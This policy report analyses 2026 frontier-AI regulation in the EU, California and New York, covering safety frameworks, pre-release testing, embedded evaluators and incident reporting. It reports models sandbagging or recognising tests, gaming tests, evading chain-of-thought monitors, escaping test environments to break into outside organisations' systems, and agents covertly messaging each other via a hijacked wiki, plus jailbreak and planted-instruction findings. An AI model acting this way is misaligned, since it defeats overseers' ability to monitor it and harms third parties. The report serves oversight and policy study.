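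In all three places, the company decides whether to release the model. It can still release a model that reaches the tier if it argues that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Code requires the company to explain to the AI Office how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The state laws require the framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments before releasing a model, but they do not specify who should make the final decision.

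The public would learn more under the American rules. By the release date, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessment and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, and would probably redact some about biological weapons. In Europe, the AI Office would receive the full report, but the public would get a summary only if publication were necessary to assess or reduce the risk. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes the same condition in its comparison of the Code with state laws. Europeans might therefore learn about the model's risks from a document the developer published to comply with California law.

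If the developer kept the model for its own use, it would have to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months, instead of publishing a transparency report for the American public.

### One document for both sides of the Atlantic

OpenAI published its framework in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. It is both the complete framework that California requires and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. The company also kept its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

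OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's concept and California's catastrophic risk, so that one text works for the EU and California. It takes its four risk categories from the Code and adds California's list of crimes to the definition of loss of control. It refers to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The company reassesses the framework every 12 months, as the Code requires, and publishes major changes within 30 days, as California requires. Its main American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code.

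OpenAI's combined document sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN risks and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing before release, which is plausible for influence campaigns that develop over weeks. The full version in Brussels may contain manipulation tiers that the summary leaves out. If it does not, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code on this point.

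The document is also vague about who decides whether a model has reached a tier. It calls the decision a "holistic judgment" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company approves releases. A reader in California or Europe needs both documents to understand the process.

### How company frameworks measure up

Researchers have compared company frameworks with the Code and with safety practice in older industries. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. Such a comparison shows where the Code builds on existing practice, but it provides little evidence of compliance with the final text.

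According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 20 companies had made the promise first agreed in Seoul by December 2025, but only 12 had published a safety policy. Mistral AI, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code, was not among the 12.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment, scored the frameworks of the same 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, and they took their criteria from an earlier proposal based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies in a much younger industry would probably score badly against such criteria.

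A second calculation avoids most of that problem. For each criterion, the researchers took the best score that any of the 12 companies had achieved. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54% overall, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which needs no new science. These figures are good evidence that many companies could promise more than they do.

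The grades are weaker evidence about how safely companies behave. The researchers graded written commitments, so a careless company with a polished document would score higher than a careful one with a brief document. The study also predates the Commission's power to fine providers, which began in August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

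### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that companies decide for themselves how much risk is too much. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risks relative to competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could allow standards to fall across the industry.

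California's SB 53 may make the problem worse because it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A company that promises to stop at a specific test score can face a penalty if it carries on, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

Developers reply that rules need to be flexible while the science is immature. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law preserves "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures", and praised flexible standards when announcing that it would sign the Code. The argument is strongest for risks that nobody can measure well. No regulator could say today what score on a manipulation test would show that a model endangers an election. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where OpenAI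 has already written a tier that a regulator could apply to every developer.

A government could set the greatest risk it will tolerate and still let developers choose how to stay below it. Neither the EU nor the two states have done so, although the Code at least requires companies to defend the limits they choose. Since August 2025, the AI Office has discussed risk management with providers in what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues". Officials could use these talks to press a company to lower a tier or widen a safety margin. Because the full frameworks are confidential, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the officials had succeeded.

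## Testing a model before release

A developer that has promised to stop at a certain level of danger has to find out whether its model has reached that level. It does so mainly by testing. Governments and independent groups in Europe and the United States also run their own tests. Even in the EU, where the Commission can demand access, no public body has to test a model before it goes on sale.

### How an evaluation runs

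Testing often starts before training has finished. The developer gives testers a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during development, and often a later copy close to the one it plans to release.

Good testing needs more access than a customer gets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside groups versions of its models with and without safeguards for work on cyberattacks and biology. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone who gets past the refusal could use that ability. Some groups could also read the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

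Testers then choose among several methods:

| Test | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question sets** | Ask hard specialist questions with known answers, for example on virology | Whether the model has expert knowledge | Whether anyone could turn that knowledge into a weapon |
| **Agent tasks** | Give the model software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network | Whether it can complete a long chain of steps | How it would fare against real defenders |
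| **Expert probing** | Ask specialists to try their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a beginner | Where the model gives detailed practical help | How real beginners would perform |
| **Uplift studies** | Compare people who use the model with people who don't | How much the model improves human performance | Whether the result holds for attackers with months to spend |
| **Attacks on safeguards** | Try to get past refusals and filters | Whether a weakness exists and how hard it is to find | Whether other weaknesses remain |
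| **Behaviour tests** | Put the model in situations where it could deceive people or break rules | Whether it misbehaves in those situations | Whether it behaves well elsewhere |

In capability tests, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may have needed better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Testers therefore spend much of their time on "elicitation", drawing out everything a model can do.

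Sometimes outsiders check the developer's methods instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. Such a review can find mistakes in an experiment, but the reviewers still rely on the developer's data.

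The testers then report their findings to the developer, which often summarises them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The findings do not normally bind the developer when it decides whether to release the model.

### What government tests have found

The UK institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

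The result showed that a model could carry out a long attack from beginning to end, but it is a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A well-protected company would also be a harder target, because the test network had no active defenders and Mythos faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

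The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that safeguards have improved but can still be broken. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. That would discourage a casual user, but a determined group could easily spend seven hours.

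In September 2025 the American center, CAISI, published a broader comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

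These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. However, American companies may have trained their models to resist a well-known technique, so the comparison could overstate how well those models resist newer ones. CAISI also has instructions to promote American interests, which is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the work. Because DeepSeek had already released the models, CAISI could use the results to warn users but not to influence the release.

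Private testing can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

### The American framework and the licensing argument

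CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He instructed the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on a classified method for measuring a model's cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order contains no equivalent measure for biology. Unless the unpublished framework also covers biology, it could miss a model that has dangerous biological abilities but is mediocre at hacking.

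Developers can use the framework to ask whether it covers an unreleased model, to give the government access to the model, and to help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The general public could wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, PPC Land reported. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for most evaluations.

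The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* highlights. Yet Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that within weeks the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

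Critics on the left and right call this licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Lawfare, which covers national security law, did so in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

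The legal argument against this description is that nobody has to apply for anything. Just Security, another legal publication, notes that the order relies on no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt to impose it. But a court can only rule on a dispute that someone brings. The government acted against Anthropic under separate export-control powers, and OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, so neither case tested whether a company could refuse to take part in the framework.

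On balance, the critics are right about the effect, because for several weeks the government decided when the public could use two leading models. But this control is less predictable than ordinary licensing, where an applicant can usually look up the criteria, the deadline and the way to appeal. The administration has published none of these for frontier models. The Center for American Progress worries about hypothetical cases in which a president favours one company or gives one political party early access. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly and let courts review its use.

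*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, finds some value in the same order. A compulsory system would need a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous, and the government is now building a benchmark to do this for cyberattacks. The benchmark is classified, though, so outside researchers cannot check whether it works.

### Consent in Britain, legal powers in Brussels

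UK AISI also relies on agreements. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, neither of which is legally binding. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had worked with both the American and British institutes and with private evaluators. The two governments have also tested some models jointly.

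Britain's institute still publishes its results, including unflattering ones, while CAISI has stopped publishing. But a company unhappy with the British findings could refuse the institute access to its next model. The institute does not certify models as safe, so a developer cannot present a completed evaluation as official approval.

The EU makes developers responsible for testing. Under the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model with systemic risk. It can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it looked for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

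The second exception is understandable, because few groups can test models for biological weapons risks or loss of control, and they are in high demand. But it also gives companies little reason to help new evaluators get started. The Code partly makes up for this after release, when signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

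The Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses.

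These powers suit an investigation better than a routine check before launch. The AI Office might not receive a company's full report on a model until the day the model goes on the market. American officials learned about GPT-5.6's abilities before its launch, although they had no legal right to the information.

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

Testers who have little time tend to underestimate what a model can do. METR said in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more elicitation would have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. Both accounts can be true. A model may improve between an early checkpoint and its release, so testers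 have to repeat important tests on the final version, close to launch.

METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. A model that finds a shortcut to a high score can look more capable than it is, so testers have to review how it got its results as well as count its successes.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, good results reveal little about how it will behave with real users. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. Reading the chain of thought can help, because a model sometimes writes that it suspects a test. But the same system card found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

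Test awareness undermines tests of behaviour much more than tests of skill. Mythos completed the British institute's network attack whether or not it recognised the simulation, so the finding about its ability stands. But a model that declines a chance to deceive its operators in a test it recognises may still deceive them later. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that even without test awareness, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model follows its developers' intentions, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

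Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers needed its written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for accuracy and confidentiality, and several evaluators published reports after that review, but readers could not tell what testers had been unable to include. It is reasonable to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help an attacker.

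Testers also depend on the companies they examine, for permission to see unreleased models and sometimes for payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment conditional on the result. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it free access to models.

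### Evaluators inside the companies

Some risks appear long before a model is ready for release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incidents that came to light in summer 2026, because the problems arose earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

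METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. Several companies gave it their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose.

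Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to bring independent evaluators inside with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

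The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That section, from Anthropic's August report, covers AI systems that do AI research, a concern because they could speed up the development of more powerful systems. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this awkward finding, which is some evidence that the arrangement works.

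A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

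OpenAI began its own programme in November with four groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents it as a pilot, and each group has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says they will examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.
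- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

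The rules on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so.

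*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind outsiders have the most difficulty examining, but it cannot publish results about that model. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

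Transluce writes that it does not have access comparable to an employee's, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

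The funding of evaluations is a further concern. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

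An evaluator that refuses payment may still not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors. A bank supervisor works for a public authority and cannot be sent away by the bank, whereas Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it.

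## Reporting incidents and enforcing the rules

When a model causes harm or gets out of its developer's control, the authorities usually depend on the developer to tell them. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Both companies told the European Commission, which has since demanded more information and may open formal investigations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested, and California's reporting duty probably didn't cover the break-ins.

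### What developers must report

Under the AI Act, a company whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The definition also refers to an "AI system", such as a finished chatbot, so it does not fit a model in a laboratory well.

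The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for signatories to report incidents and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents. California and New York use a separate term, "critical safety incident".

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | The harms in the AI Act's definition, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Closely follows California's definition |
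| **First report due** | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Who receives it** | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
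| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Code's deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, the only deadline is the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

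California's definition is much narrower. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so an incident in which a model broke into a company and copied its customer records would not normally qualify. The fourth category covers deception by a model and requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The public learns little about incidents under either system. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The European Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file early.

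Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025.

### Tests that reached real companies

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, two of them left a sealed test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) identifies the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests.

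In another case, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of its test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

In a different kind of incident in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers found the wiki, so a reporting duty that starts when the developer notices a problem would have helped little.

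There may also have been an early warning. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports second-hand that safety experts found OpenAI staff had seen unusual communications during tests in May and let the training run continue. If this is right, a duty to report near misses could have alerted officials two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who knew, and when

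The main public events were these:

- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems.
- **31 July:** Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to Foo (2026), a Reuters report.
- **2 August:** The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models.
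- **24 August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident.
- **5 September:** OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident. The Commission later said it had received an incident report about it.
- **18 September:** Google disclosed its Gemini incident.
- **9 October:** The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.
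- **Mid-October:** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that formal EU investigations were close.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. If it covered the models involved, each company had to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model had caused it. Both told the Commission before they told the public, but the officials did not say when, or whether the companies had filed formal reports, so outsiders can't tell whether either company met the deadline.

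The timing of the wiki report is just as unclear. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed it but would not say when. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company acknowledged it. That looks late, but the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing harm. OpenAI said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such cases and promised to propose its own within weeks.

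California law probably did not require a report on the break-ins. Neither company disclosed any death or injury, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The state could try to rely on the category for models that deceive their developers, but it would have to show that the models used deception to defeat their developer's controls and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 also does not require reports about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but only encourages them.

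New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, the same definition would have caused the same difficulties, with less time to resolve them.

### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission probably first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Huxiu's summary gives 29 August as the date they were sent, but according to the article itself, that was when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them.

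Accounts also differ on who received the requests. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, says the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security, then sought more information on transparency and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relies on the news site Euractiv, says the security questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models and the copyright questions to more than 30 firms. Mätzler's account may explain the difference. He says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties.

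The security questions covered how companies protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen added on 9 October that the requests asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

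The Commission's AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg places these requests in October, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on 9 October, so they appear to have been a second round after the August letters.

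Euronews wrote on 14 October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. This was true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it could do so that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

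### The research exemption

Any formal case will face a dispute about what the Act covers. The companies' best argument rests on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu reads these definitions together to mean that a company has no duty to assess, secure or report on a model it has never offered to anyone.

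The Hugging Face case supports this argument, because OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. In October, lawyers raised the same objection about both companies because the incidents happened during testing. A sensible reason for an exemption is that researchers need to be able to build and discard experimental models without preparing a regulatory file on each.

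*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. One of the Act's explanatory recitals gives this view some support. It says the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to build its commercial products might fail the first condition, and a model that breaks into other people's accounts might fail the second. But recitals only help judges interpret the articles and cannot override them.

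Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the entire life cycle of a model. This argument is strongest for a model that its developer later sells. A developer may have to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk while still training it, which would make little sense if no related duty could apply before launch. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

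*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes a middle position, concluding that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. This view has some influence in Brussels because Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Whether a company must report can depend on which models happen to be involved. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to customers by July, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU, the company had duties for at least one of the two models. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

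The exemption is a strong defence if a company never intends to sell the model, but a weak one if the model is a few weeks from launch. The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute by building a case about the products the two companies sell. A company that can't contain a research model may be protecting its commercial models just as badly, and the August questions about containment and security would help officials find out whether this is so.

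Internal models are less of a problem for California's law, because the safety frameworks required by SB 53 must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to Huxiu, Illinois also treats development as a trigger for regulation, although the state laws' main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

### American inquiries

The FTC is conducting the main public federal inquiry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

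No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to report a rogue model, so the FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, the agency could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff did. This power has no equivalent of the research exemption, because the agency would judge the company's conduct and statements whether or not the model was on sale. But a company that had promised little would be harder to pursue, and the break-ins harmed other businesses more directly than they harmed consumers.

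The FTC also has less power to punish a first offence than the Commission does. It usually cannot seek a civil penalty the first time a company breaks the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it usually obtains an order governing the company's conduct, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Such an order could still be costly. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant expense and changes to how it designs its models.

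California's attorney general has not announced any action over the break-ins. The easiest route would be to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke its own safety framework, since SB 53 makes that a violation even if the incident did not have to be reported.

### The Commission's powers and the size of the fines

The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over model providers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as an escalating sequence. Officials first request documents and information, and can then evaluate the model themselves. After that, they can require the provider to comply with the Act or add safeguards and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

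The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the company before it demands access or corrective measures. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Competition officials use a similar procedure to settle cases without a finding of wrongdoing. In the summer cases, a binding commitment about how a company isolates its test environments might be more useful than a fine several years later.

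A fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual turnover) and €15 million

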